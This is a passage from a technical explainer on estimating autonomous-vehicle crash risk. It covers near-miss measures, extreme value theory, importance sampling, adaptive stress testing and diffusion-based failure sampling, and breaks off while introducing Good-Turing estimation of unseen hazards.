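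TTC also doesn't measure how hard a collision is to avoid. A car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s from 60 m away also has a TTC of 3 seconds, but it has to brake twice as hard as the car in the first example. *Required deceleration* measures this as the constant braking that would just prevent the collision. It equals $v^2/2d$ for a closing speed $v$ and a gap $d$, which gives 1.7 m/s² in the first case and 3.3 m/s² in the second. It doesn't account for steering, reaction time or grip. For example, almost any car can brake at 3.3 m/s² on dry asphalt, but not on ice.

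*Post-encroachment time* (PET) is the time between one road user leaving the spot where two paths cross and the other arriving there. It requires no assumption about future motion and suits crossing traffic. But Salah, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* that it can't be calculated until the encounter is over. PET can also be long even when a crash was narrowly avoided. If a car brakes hard, stops a metre short of a pedestrian and drives on four seconds after they have passed, the PET is four seconds.

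Salah and colleagues conclude from 56 sources that no single measure is valid for every kind of conflict. In *Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving*, Puphal, Probst and Eggert (2023) propose replacing the single predicted path with a probability distribution that spreads out over time. The risk then depends on how much two vehicles' distributions overlap. They stretch each distribution along the direction of travel, because otherwise two cars passing side by side in neighbouring lanes would look as dangerous as two cars crossing at a right angle. In their earlier tests, this approach recognised crashes at least 1.1 seconds ahead, while TTC recognised only crashes between vehicles in line, about 0.7 seconds ahead. However, the approach requires extra assumptions about how fast the uncertainty grows.

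### Two ways to fit the tail

Extreme value theory is usually written for large values, so engineers first put a minus sign in front of the TTC. A TTC of 0.5 seconds becomes −0.5, which is larger than −1.5, and a crash has a value of zero.

In the *block maxima* method, they divide the record into blocks, for example of 20 minutes, and keep only the most extreme value from each. If the maxima of many independent values settle into a stable distribution as the blocks grow, it must be a *generalised extreme value distribution*:

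$$G(x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

The location $\mu$ is roughly where the maxima lie, and the scale $\sigma$ measures how widely they spread. The shape $\xi$ determines how quickly the tail falls off. If $\xi$ is positive, the tail is heavy and very extreme values remain fairly likely. If $\xi$ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially. If $\xi$ is negative, values above a fixed limit have zero probability. The chance of a crash in one block is $1-G(0)$.

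The *peaks over threshold* method keeps every encounter beyond a chosen threshold. For a high enough threshold, the amount $y$ by which an encounter exceeds it approximately follows a *generalised Pareto distribution*, with the same shape $\xi$ but its own scale:

$$P(Y>y) = \left(1+\xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The peaks-over-threshold method uses more of the data than the block maxima method, since a block with three close encounters contributes all three. But the result can depend heavily on the threshold, and the analyst has to make sure one long encounter counts only once.

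### A worked example

Suppose a vehicle drives 100,000 km and has 200 encounters with a TTC under 1.5 seconds. After the change of sign, the threshold is −1.5 and the excess is $y = 1.5 - \text{TTC}$, so a crash means an excess of 1.5 seconds. Suppose the fit gives a scale of 0.3 seconds and a shape of −0.10. The chance that one of these encounters ends in a crash is then $(1 - 0.10 \times 1.5/0.3)^{10} = 0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. With 200 encounters, the expected number of crashes is about 0.2 per 100,000 km.

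With the same 200 encounters and the same scale, other shapes give very different answers:

| Shape $\xi$ | Encounters under 0.9 s | Encounters under 0.5 s | Crashes per 100,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| −0.10 | 21 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.15 | 19 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| −0.20 | 16 | 0.8 | None |

Changing the shape from −0.10 to −0.15 divides the estimated crash rate by ten, and changing it to −0.20 reduces the rate to zero. This happens because a negative shape limits the excess to $\sigma/|\xi|$. At −0.10, the limit is 3 seconds, well beyond the 1.5 seconds that corresponds to a collision. At −0.20, the limit is exactly 1.5 seconds, so the curve reaches zero at the point of collision. The estimate of no crashes therefore comes from the equation and isn't evidence that the vehicle cannot crash.

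These curves are hard to distinguish using the data. Below 0.9 seconds, the curves with shapes of −0.10 and −0.20 predict 21 and 16 encounters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The curves differ mostly closer to the collision, where there are few or no encounters.

An estimate is therefore of little use without an interval. In large samples, the standard error of the shape is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.064 for 200 encounters and a shape of −0.10. A 95% interval then runs from about −0.22 to 0.02 and includes every shape in the table. If the scale is also allowed to vary, the usual large-sample approximation gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.9 crashes per 100,000 km. The rule of three gives a limit of 3 when the same distance is driven without a crash, so the extra modelling lowers the limit by only just over a third.

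More driving narrows the interval considerably. Over a million kilometres, the vehicle would have about 2,000 such encounters, and the same approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.46 crashes per 100,000 km. Counting crashes over the same distance would probably find about two, which gives an interval of 0.02 to 0.72. The near-miss interval is just over half as wide, but it relies on the curve having the right form all the way to zero.

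The interval doesn't account for error from a badly chosen threshold. If the threshold is too loose, say 4 seconds, ordinary traffic dominates the fit and the theory no longer applies. If it is too strict, too few encounters remain. Analysts usually repeat the fit at several thresholds and look for a range over which the shape stays stable.

Software can also violate the smoothness assumption. If an emergency brake takes over whenever the TTC falls below one second, encounters between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds show how the ordinary planner behaves, while the outcome of closer ones depends on the brake. A curve fitted mostly to encounters above one second provides little information about how often the brake fails.

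### How the choice of measure changes the estimate

A TTC of zero marks the moment of contact, but the crash may have become unavoidable much earlier. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s, so braking alone cannot keep it from hitting a stationary object once the TTC falls below 1.25 seconds. At 5 m/s, the threshold is 0.3 seconds. A TTC of one second therefore means a nearly certain crash at 20 m/s but is routine at 5 m/s, for example when parking. An analyst who pools the two speeds fits one curve to situations with very different risks.

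In *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2016) compared measuring closeness to a collision with measuring closeness to an *inevitable collision state*, from which no action can prevent the crash. They found the second measure more robust. Their *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (2017) reports that the choice of threat measure significantly affects the conclusions. Two teams using the same recordings and statistical method could therefore disagree about whether a vehicle is safe enough because they measure closeness differently.

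The *Brake Threat Number*, the required deceleration divided by the available deceleration, avoids part of the problem. It reaches one when braking can no longer prevent the collision, whatever the speed. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) applies it to field data from Volvo cars and uses several criteria together to choose the threshold. But the available deceleration depends on the road surface, which the vehicle also has to estimate.

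### Crash risk from a few seconds of sensor data

Anis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, tried to estimate crash risk from 20-second driving segments that Waymo publishes for research. The segments came from six urban sites, two each in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, with positions recorded ten times a second. The researchers excluded pedestrians and cyclists and calculated a two-dimensional TTC for every pair of vehicles. This TTC assumes constant acceleration and steering angle, so it also covers turns and lane changes. Each pair with a TTC below 3 seconds became one block, represented by its lowest TTC, which left 45 to 108 values per site.

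Because they had so little data, they used a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, in which the sites within a city share information but keep their own parameters. They also let the location and scale depend on the vehicles' speed and acceleration. Compared with the simplest model, this lowered a standard score for fit and complexity, where lower is better, by 6% to 11%.

The estimated shapes vary far more than those in the worked example. In the simplest model, the shape is −0.546 for Phoenix and 0.299 for San Francisco. In a model that includes speed and acceleration, the Phoenix shape is 0.015. With the simplest model's published average parameters, the crash formula gives a crash in about 3.4% of the San Francisco encounters and 0.05% of those in Phoenix, even though the Phoenix encounters were closer, with an average TTC of 1.3 seconds against 2.1. A rate of 3.4% would mean about five crashes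 among the 153 San Francisco encounters, which is hard to believe for a few short recordings.

Anis and colleagues prefer the more flexible model, and they tested it on encounters left out of the fit. Across the six sites, it predicts a total of 83 encounters with a TTC under 0.9 seconds, and they observed 76. It predicts 22 under 0.5 seconds, where they observed 15, and about five under 0.2 seconds, where they observed two. The counts under 0.2 seconds are tiny, but the relative error grows as encounters get closer to a collision, where the estimate matters most.

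Part of the problem may be that the model treats vehicles as circles and counts a collision when two circles touch. A circle around a car 4.8 m long extends more than half a metre into the next lane, so the model can count ordinary side-by-side driving as a collision. The theory also gives less support than usual when a block is a single encounter, because the 200 successive TTC values in it are far from independent.

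In *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) later replaced the circles with rectangles and added near misses with kerbs and medians. ("COR" stands for crash occurrence risk.) They studied 28 sites along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami, ten of them intersections, using 11-second recordings from the Argoverse 2 dataset. They fitted the model to 70% of the encounters and tested whether it could identify the severe ones among the rest.

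The reported AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen severe encounter above a milder one, and a random guess scores 0.5. For conflicts between vehicles, the model scored 0.89 between intersections and 0.82 at intersections. For conflicts with kerbs and medians, it scored 0.79 and 0.75. These are good scores, but the inputs include the distance and relative speed during the same encounter. TTC is roughly the distance divided by the relative speed, so the model may partly be recalculating TTC. The AUC also measures only how well the model ranks encounters. The predicted values were again too high for the most severe encounters and too low for milder ones.

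The shape parameter remained unstable. For vehicle conflicts at intersections, it was −0.305 when all sites shared the same parameters and −0.684 when some parameters could differ between sites. The recordings also came from a collection that deliberately favours unusual and interactive scenes, so they can't show how often such scenes occur per kilometre. Anis and colleagues therefore describe their result as a measure of relative risk, not a prediction of the number of crashes. It would still help in deciding which intersection to rebuild first, but an acceptance criterion needs an absolute rate.

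### Checks against recorded crashes

Neither study compared its estimates with actual crashes. Waymo had removed the exact places and dates from its recordings, and the locations in the Miami crash records were too imprecise to match crashes to near misses.

*Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) provides the most relevant check. It used a 250,000 km field test and found the estimated frequency of rear-end collisions "reasonable" in relation to an estimate from crash statistics. This shows that the extrapolation can come close to the right value without any crashes in the data. But the comparison relies on statistics from other vehicles, because the test was far too short to confirm the rate directly. Puphal and colleagues put the number of accidents on German roads at 0.1 to 5 per million kilometres, so 250,000 km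 would produce about one at most.

Rear-end collisions also suit the method. Drivers brake a little late fairly often and much too late occasionally, so near misses and crashes form a continuous series. Success with these collisions is weak evidence that the method works for crashes in which the vehicle never braked.

### Crashes that leave no near misses

If a vehicle's perception system cannot recognise an overturned trailer, the vehicle will not brake for it. It will hit the trailer at full speed unless it happens to be in another lane. Its log may contain thousands of near misses with cars that it detected but none that resembles this crash, so extrapolating from those near misses does not estimate the risk of hitting the trailer.

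In the worked example, the fit gave 0.2 crashes per 100,000 km. If the vehicle also hits one undetectable obstacle per million kilometres, the true rate is 0.3 per 100,000 km. A test of 100,000 km has a 90% chance of containing no such obstacle, in which case the fitted curve would be the same as if the danger did not exist. The method can therefore miss the risk from open-class events, which is the hardest part to estimate by other means.

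A related problem is that the log comes from the perception system under test. If that system fails to detect a cyclist who passes half a second away, it records no near miss, so a vehicle with worse perception can have a safer-looking log. Missing a random 30% of encounters would lower the estimated crash rate by 30%, which is tolerable. But if the system misses mainly the closest encounters, the estimated shape changes too. In the table above, shapes of −0.10 and −0.15 differ by only one or two encounters under 0.5 seconds, but by a factor of ten in crashes.

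Errors can also produce false near misses. For example, if the tracking software swaps the identities of two cars, one of them seems to jump towards the vehicle. Salah and colleagues cite work showing that a perception system can do well on standard detection tests and still produce tracks too unstable to use for judging conflicts. They also cite a review by Arun and colleagues, who found that researchers studying near misses mostly assume the recorded tracks are correct.

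One reply is that perception often fails only partly. A system that has trouble with trailers may detect most of them late, at 20 m instead of 80 m, and brake hard. Those encounters appear in the log and can reveal the weakness before a crash. The objection still holds for objects that the system never detects.

Engineers can also measure the encounters without relying on the vehicle's own perception. Roadside lidar works in the dark and has a range of up to about 100 m, though heavy rain, fog and snow reduce it. Drones have a clear view from above but can stay up only briefly. Either can record a cyclist whom the vehicle missed. Engineers can also reprocess the vehicle's raw sensor data with slower software that uses later frames to find objects in earlier ones. This helps only if the raw data show the object and the slower software doesn't miss it too. These checks can recover near misses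 that the vehicle overlooked, but they can't reveal near misses with an object that never appeared during the test.

Near misses can also serve as a warning, which is a less demanding use. Åsljung's doctoral thesis, *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposes monitoring deployed vehicles with extreme value theory and compares this with waiting for crashes. In a fictitious development project, the monitor significantly reduced the risk from releasing an unsafe function. It could react to a vehicle that brakes late for cyclists before anyone is hurt, but not to a vehicle that never detects them.

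## Estimating failure probability in simulation

In simulation, engineers can create a dangerous encounter, vary it and run it through to a collision, so they don't need to extrapolate from near misses. They want to know the *failure probability* ($p_s$ in the risk sum), which is the chance that the system fails when conditions occur as often as they do on the road.

"Failure" needs a definition that a computer can check. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) points out that correct driving is hard to specify, since a car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. The paper therefore uses a continuous measure of safety, such as the lowest time to collision (TTC) in a run, and estimates the probability that this measure falls below a threshold in normal traffic. Most of the methods below also need a continuous measure, because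 it shows which of two safe runs came closer to failing.

### The cost of random simulation

The simplest method is *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which engineers draw conditions at random, as often as they occur in real driving, and count the failures. If the failure probability is $P$, then $n$ runs produce about $nP$ failures, and chance makes that count vary by about $\sqrt{nP}$. The relative standard error of the estimate is therefore about $1/\sqrt{nP}$, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If the system fails once in a million runs on average, 100 failures take about 100 million runs. A 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10% takes about 384 million.

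*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy et al., 2026) reports that 2,000 random runs of a commercial truck planner took 26 hours, or about 47 seconds per run. At that speed, 100 million runs would take 150 years on one machine and cost about $1.6 million at the study's rate of $1.20 an hour. A thousand machines could finish in eight weeks, but engineers would have to repeat the runs for each new scenario or software release.

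Simpler simulators are faster, but estimating a small failure probability can still take many runs. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting et al., 2024) ran a toy lunar lander simulation two billion times to collect a reference set of failures. The estimated failure probability was 5.6 in ten million, and the runs took the equivalent of 520 days on a single processor core.

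### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* means simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and weighting the results to correct for it. Let $x$ stand for everything that varies between runs, such as speeds, distances and sensor errors. Let $p(x)$ be its probability density on the road and $q(x)$ the density from which the engineers draw it. If $I(x)$ is 1 when the system fails and 0 otherwise, the failure probability is

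$$P = \int I(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \int I(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx$$

The second form is an average over conditions drawn from $q$, so the engineers can estimate it from $n$ such runs:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,w(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If conditions are a thousand times as common in the simulation as on the road, a failure in them counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as the sampling distribution $q$ gives a nonzero probability to every condition in which the system can fail.

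In the pedestrian crossing example from the first section, the system failed in one run out of 32 when the engineer drew the speeds evenly, but would fail in only one real crossing in a thousand. If every failure has the same weight, that weight is 32/1,000, or 0.032. In 3,200 runs, about 100 fail, and their weights add up to about 3.2. Dividing by 3,200 gives the correct failure probability of 0.1%, with a relative error of about 10%. Random simulation would need about 100,000 runs for the same precision.

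In theory, the engineers could find $P$ from a single run. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) gives the ideal sampling density as $I(x)\,p(x)/P$, which is the natural density restricted to failures. Every run drawn from this density fails and has a weight of exactly $P$. But constructing it requires already knowing $P$ and where the failures are, so practical methods try to approximate it.

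### Finding a sampling distribution

In the *cross-entropy method*, engineers choose a family of distributions, often a mixture of a few bell curves, and make a first guess at its parameters. They draw a batch of runs, keep those that came closest to failure, and fit the distribution to them, weighting each run to correct for how it was drawn. The next batch starts closer to failure. After several rounds, many runs fail, and engineers use a final weighted batch to estimate the failure probability. Gao and Karniadakis note that the standard method discards most of its runs and that bell curves work poorly when there are many variables. Their version uses all the runs and adds a heavy-tailed component so that later batches still include extreme conditions.

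*Subset simulation* divides one rare event into a series of more common ones. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, write the failure probability as a product:

$$P = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_T \mid F_{T-1})$$

$F_1$ might be a TTC below 3 seconds, $F_2$ a TTC below 2 seconds, and so on until $F_T$, a collision. If engineers set each level so that a tenth of the runs from the previous one reach it, six levels reach a probability of one in a million. To get more runs at a level, they slightly change the conditions of runs that already reached it and keep the new runs that also reach it. With 5,400 runs per level, or about 32,000 in total, the error would be about 10% if the runs were independent. They aren't, because each is a small change to another, so a 10% error takes more runs, though typically still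 far fewer than 100 million.

Some industry practitioners already use subset simulation or something similar in their scenario tests, according to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that includes practitioners' views on published testing techniques. They saw the large number of variables in a driving scenario as the main limitation.

A neural network can replace the bell curves. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trained one to generate sensor noise that causes collisions, and up to 21.34% of its samples did. But for an unbiased estimate, engineers also need each sample's density $q(x)$ to calculate its weight, and a network that generates convincing failures doesn't necessarily provide that density.

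### How a missed failure region lowers the estimate

Suppose a system fails when a car cuts in on a wet road, which has a probability of one in a million per run, or when a cyclist crosses at dusk, which has a probability of four in a million. The true failure probability is five in a million. Suppose also that the sampler has found the wet-road failures and puts nearly all its runs there, so that it draws the dusk cyclist only once in a million runs.

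In a study of 10,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that the cyclist never appears. The estimate is then about one in a million, a fifth of the true value. The computed error may be only a few per cent, because it measures how much the weighted results vary among the study's runs, none of which contains the cyclist. In the other 1% of studies, one cyclist crash with a weight of four raises the estimate to about 400 in a million. The average over all studies is still correct, so the method is unbiased, but an engineer who runs one study will almost certainly get a figure far too low.

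In one scenario in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, the cross-entropy method drew too few failures from two outlying regions and too many from a rare region. One cause of this kind of error, according to Helal and Elvira, is that some methods move the whole sampling distribution towards the single best example found so far, so it settles on one way of failing and neglects the others.

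One precaution is to use a *defensive mixture*, which draws some of the runs from the natural distribution $p$. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) do this in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. If half the runs come from $p$, then $q$ is at least half of $p$ everywhere, so no weight can exceed two. Because the weights are bounded, they can prove an upper limit on the failure probability that holds at a chosen confidence for a finite number of runs. In an adaptive cruise control example, this limit approached the true value faster than the standard limit for random simulation.

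However, one term in the formula remains even if the sampler is perfect. At 95% confidence and with half the runs natural, this term is about $17/n$, so showing that a failure probability is below one in a million takes at least 17 million runs. A requirement like this is hard to avoid, because only the natural half of the runs protects against a failure region that the sampler never targeted, and those runs find it no faster than random simulation would.

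### Dense reinforcement learning and the "curse of rarity"

The best-known use of importance sampling in driving is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to become dangerous at selected moments. These cars normally drive as people do in recorded traffic, but occasionally a neural network makes one of them more likely than a human driver to cut in or brake. The weight of a run is the product, over all time steps, of the natural probability of each manoeuvre divided by the probability the network gave it.

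The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour through trial and reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on a related task because nearly all the training data came from harmless moments. The researchers therefore removed those moments and joined the critical ones together, which is what "dense" refers to. For a two-lane highway, they discarded 99.78% of the time steps.

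In that environment, random simulation needed 190 million tests of 400 metres each to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. Simulation with the trained traffic needed an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The vehicle crashed in 0.32% of tests with trained traffic, but in only 1.58 out of ten million tests with natural traffic. Each crash with trained traffic was therefore given an average weight of about 1/20,000. Without the weights, the 0.32% would overstate the crash rate by a factor of about 20,000.

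Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests, and calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each track. With so few tests, the estimate depends heavily on whether the network has learned every important way to cause a crash. For example, when they trained the network on data from its current policy, its crash rate in training rose, which looked like progress, but the resulting test environment underestimated the true crash rate. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy.

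Liu and Feng named the general problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024). When a neural network learns from driving data, only the rare critical moments help it improve, and the rest mostly add noise. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that if one sample in a million is critical, learning from all the data makes the estimated direction of improvement at least a million times more variable than learning from the critical samples alone. The problem gets worse as vehicles become safer, because critical samples become rarer.

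The variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, according to a result cited in Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint. Suppose a run has 100 independent variables and the sampler distorts each one's distribution slightly, raising the average squared weight by 10% per variable. Together, these distortions raise it by a factor of $1.1^{100}$, or almost 14,000. Feng and colleagues limit this growth by letting the traffic drive naturally at most time steps, which leaves the weight unchanged at those steps.

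Researchers have since extended the approach. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) used dense reinforcement learning to generate adaptive test environments, and other researchers have worked on samplers that find several kinds of failure at once. Until recently, most published demonstrations used simple driving software, which fails much more often than a commercial system.

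### Searching for failures without estimating their probability

A search method can be excellent at finding the examples engineers need to fix faults, yet give no usable estimate of how often the system fails. A regulator needs that estimate to decide whether the system is safe enough.

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely way to make a system fail. It treats the driving system as a black box and trains an adversary by reinforcement learning. In the truck study, this works as follows:

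1. At each time step, the adversary adds an error to the position at which the truck perceives the nearest vehicle.
2. The truck's planner reacts to the false position, and the simulator moves everything forward.
3. The adversary receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the error's probability density, so implausibly large errors cost it more than small ones.
4. If the run ends without a collision, the adversary pays a large penalty, which increases with the closest distance between the vehicles. If the run ends in a collision, it pays nothing.
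5. The learning algorithm adjusts the adversary to increase its total reward, and the next run begins.

Over many runs, the adversary learns to cause collisions with errors that are as plausible as possible. But once it has found one reliable way to do this, it gains little by searching for another.

*Diffusion-based failure sampling*, which Delecki and colleagues introduced, tries to reproduce the whole range of failures. A *diffusion model* is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. Here each sample is a full sequence of disturbances. The method has five steps:

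1. Draw sequences from the natural noise distribution, simulate them and record how close each run came to failure.
2. Set a threshold that a fixed share of the runs fall below, for example the worst 30%.
3. Train the diffusion model to generate a sequence for a requested level of danger, using the runs beyond the threshold.
4. Request new sequences with levels of danger between the current threshold and failure, simulate them and record what actually happened.
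5. Add the results to the data, tighten the threshold and repeat until it reaches failure.

Delecki and colleagues compared the two methods on the lunar lander. They measured coverage, the share of real failures (from the two billion random runs) that had a generated failure close by. Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail in 91% of runs but covered 3% of the real failures. Diffusion sampling made it fail in 67% of runs and covered 88% of the real failures. The cross-entropy method found no failures.

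### A commercial truck planner

Warner and colleagues, from Stanford University and the trucking company Torc Robotics, applied both methods to Torc's commercial planner. In the main scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of a truck on a highway while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. After 1,000 training runs for each method, they obtained these results:

| Method | Runs | Collisions | Average log-likelihood of the noise | Computing cost per collision |
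|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The 94.6% is the chance of a collision when a trained adversary chooses the noise. The 3.1% is the share of the diffusion model's suggestions that worked. Both depend on how long the researchers trained and what they rewarded. In a preliminary test, changing one setting cut the adversary's collision rate from 96% to 3% for the same truck. Delecki and colleagues' results also show that a failure rate found this way is not the system's failure probability. Diffusion sampling made the lunar lander fail in 67% of runs and an F-16 autopilot in 69%, but random simulation put the autopilot's failure probability about 200 times higher.

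For each collision, the researchers measured how plausible the noise was by summing the logarithm of its density at every step. The averages differ by about 1,380, so typical noise from diffusion sampling is about $10^{599}$ times as likely as typical noise from adaptive stress testing. Part of the gap may come from differences in run length, since each sum stops at the collision. Even so, the adversary evidently relied on errors that are practically impossible under the noise model. Warner and colleagues report that the noise in the collisions found by diffusion sampling was about as likely as the noise in ordinary random runs.

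Those collisions may still be rare. Any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses is as likely as any other, but very few sequences contain 20 heads in a row. Similarly, each noise sequence that causes a collision may be as likely as an ordinary one, while all such sequences together have a tiny probability. The study reports no estimate of that total probability, which would require dividing each sequence's natural density by the density with which the diffusion model generates it, then averaging the resulting weights.

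By the rule of three, no collisions in the 2,000 random runs gives a 95% upper limit of 0.15% on the probability of a collision per cut-in, for this planner, scenario and noise model. If a truck met one comparable cut-in every 100 km, that limit would correspond to 15 collisions per million kilometres, three times the highest accident rate that Puphal and colleagues give for German roads. The bound is therefore far too weak to show that the truck is safe.

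The collisions are more useful for diagnosis. Warner and colleagues counted nine under diffusion sampling (3.0%, slightly below the figure in their results). In four, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically can to avoid the collision. They attribute the other five to the planner. From the stress-testing collisions, they extracted three typical noise patterns, which caused collisions again in every scenario they tried. Errors in the distance ahead mattered more than sideways errors. Engineers can use these findings even without knowing how often such errors occur.

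### Errors in the traffic and sensor models

Importance sampling corrects for the difference between $q$ and $p$, but not for any difference between $p$ and real traffic. Feng and colleagues call their estimates "unbiased" in the sense that they match, on average, the crash rate under their model of natural traffic. If that model makes sudden braking ten times too rare, and sudden braking causes 90% of real crashes, the estimated crash rate will be about a fifth of the true rate. Running more simulations would reduce the estimate's variance but not this error.

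Learning $p$ from data still requires counting rare events. Estimating a manoeuvre's frequency to within 10% takes about 100 recorded occurrences. If the manoeuvre happens once in 10 million km, recording that many takes about a billion km of driving. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs, but it doesn't reduce the driving needed to estimate $p$.

Engineers can avoid some of this by calculating the frequency of a rare combination from the frequencies of its more common parts, but the parts may not be independent. Suppose the software detects a car late in one cut-in out of 10,000, and 5% of cut-ins happen in the rain. If rain has no effect on detection, late detection in the rain occurs in five cut-ins per million. But if rain causes all the late detections, it occurs in 100 per million, 20 times as often. Engineers can't tell which figure is right from separate data on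 rain and late detection.

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) presents a traffic model that, according to its abstract, reproduces real crash rates, crash types and near misses in simulated urban driving. Matching these is a stricter test than matching average speeds and distances. But a model can match the total number of crashes and still get the mix of causes wrong. The crashes it reproduces also involve human drivers, and an automated vehicle may fail in situations that people handle easily.

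Sensor noise is hard to model. Warner and colleagues treated it as a limit that the perception system must meet, rather than measuring Torc's sensors, and argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe as in the simulation. At a distance of 50 m, their noise has a standard deviation of 2 m along the road. It is centred on the true position, and errors are independent from one step to the next, so the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step.

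Real perception errors often persist. A tracker that places a car too far to the left may keep doing so for two seconds. If errors were independent, the chance of 20 in a row being more than one standard deviation to the left would be about one in $10^{16}$. If a real tracker makes this mistake once in 10,000 encounters, a simulation that samples errors independently would almost never produce it, even though no single error is larger than the model allows. Persistent errors are also the most likely to cause trouble. When Delecki and colleagues analysed the lunar lander's failures, the main patterns were constant offsets in its perceived position and angle, which made it drift off course.

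The truck study also disturbs only the position of a vehicle that the truck has already detected. The simulator gives the planner a list of objects, so there are no camera images for the software to misread. Such a simulation can't produce a collision caused by the software failing to recognise an overturned trailer unless an engineer adds missed detections and specifies how often they occur.

### The gap between simulation and road

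Even with correct inputs, a simulator can predict the wrong outcome. Dietrich and colleagues' cruise control example deliberately includes such an error. They calculated a supposedly safe set of starting conditions for a car that brakes at 8 m/s², then simulated one that brakes at only 3 m/s². From 20 m/s, the first car stops in 25 m and the second in 67 m.

When failures are rare, a small simulator error rate can make the estimated failure probability very inaccurate. Suppose a simulator predicts the right outcome in 99.9% of encounters and estimates a failure probability of one in a million. If a tenth of the wrongly predicted encounters are real failures that it shows as safe, the true probability is about 100 in a million. A validation test that compares a thousand recorded encounters with their simulated versions would probably find about one disagreement, so the simulator would appear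 highly accurate despite this error.

Engineers can check a simulator where they have enough road data, for example by comparing how often hard braking or a TTC below 1.5 seconds occurs in the simulator and on the road. A mismatch shows that the failure estimate is unreliable, but even if the rates match, the simulator may still be wrong in conditions more extreme than those in the data. Feng and colleagues narrowed the gap between simulation and the road by using a real car on a real track, but the traffic was virtual, and they modelled only moving vehicles and the shape of the road, not conditions such as weather. Warner and colleagues did not examine this gap, so we don't know how many of the collisions in their truck study would happen on a highway.

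### Generative world models

Generative world models, which became more capable in 2025 and 2026, can make simulated scenes look more realistic. A *world model* for driving is a neural network that learns from recorded drives to predict what the sensors will record next, given the vehicle's actions. Some models also accept a written description, so an engineer could describe a mattress sliding off a pickup truck in fog and get video that tests both the perception software and the planner, without building the scene by hand.

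Such a model can help estimate $p_s$. If the system hits the mattress in 50 of 1,000 generated scenes, the estimate is 5%. This estimate is reliable only if the scenes vary as real ones do and the mattress moves like a real one, and neither is certain for an event that rarely appears in the training data. The scenes provide no information about $f_s$, how often mattresses fall off trucks, because the engineer chose to generate them.

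Generating scenes without a description doesn't solve this problem. At best, the model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, which developers often select to include more unusual scenes. If the data contain no falling mattress, the rate at which the model produces one depends on how the network generalises rather than on measurements from real roads. Even if engineers could calculate the model's density $q(x)$, they would still lack the $p(x)$ needed for the weights. They have to estimate the frequency from road records, and they have no scene to simulate for a hazard that nobody has thought to request.

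## Estimating how many hazards are still unseen

Engineers can't simulate a hazard that nobody has described, but they can get some idea of how many such hazards remain from a driving log. The more kinds of unusual event that appear only once in the log, the more kinds are probably still unseen. Statisticians have developed formulas based on this intuition, which engineers can use to try to estimate the size of Area 3 of ISO 21448, the set of unknown hazardous scenarios.

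The number of unseen hazards depends on whose knowledge counts. Birkemeyer and colleagues point out that no objective line separates known from unknown scenarios, since each manufacturer or test organisation may have its own database. Showing that a catalogue is incomplete is also much easier than showing that it is complete. They reviewed 159 papers on generating test scenarios and found gaps in every automated method that addressed all parts of a driving scene. The missing elements included gravel, motorbikes, snow and a traffic light with a broken bulb.

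### Good-Turing estimation

The *missing mass* is the total probability of all kinds of event not yet observed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on estimating it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The estimator named after them is

$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

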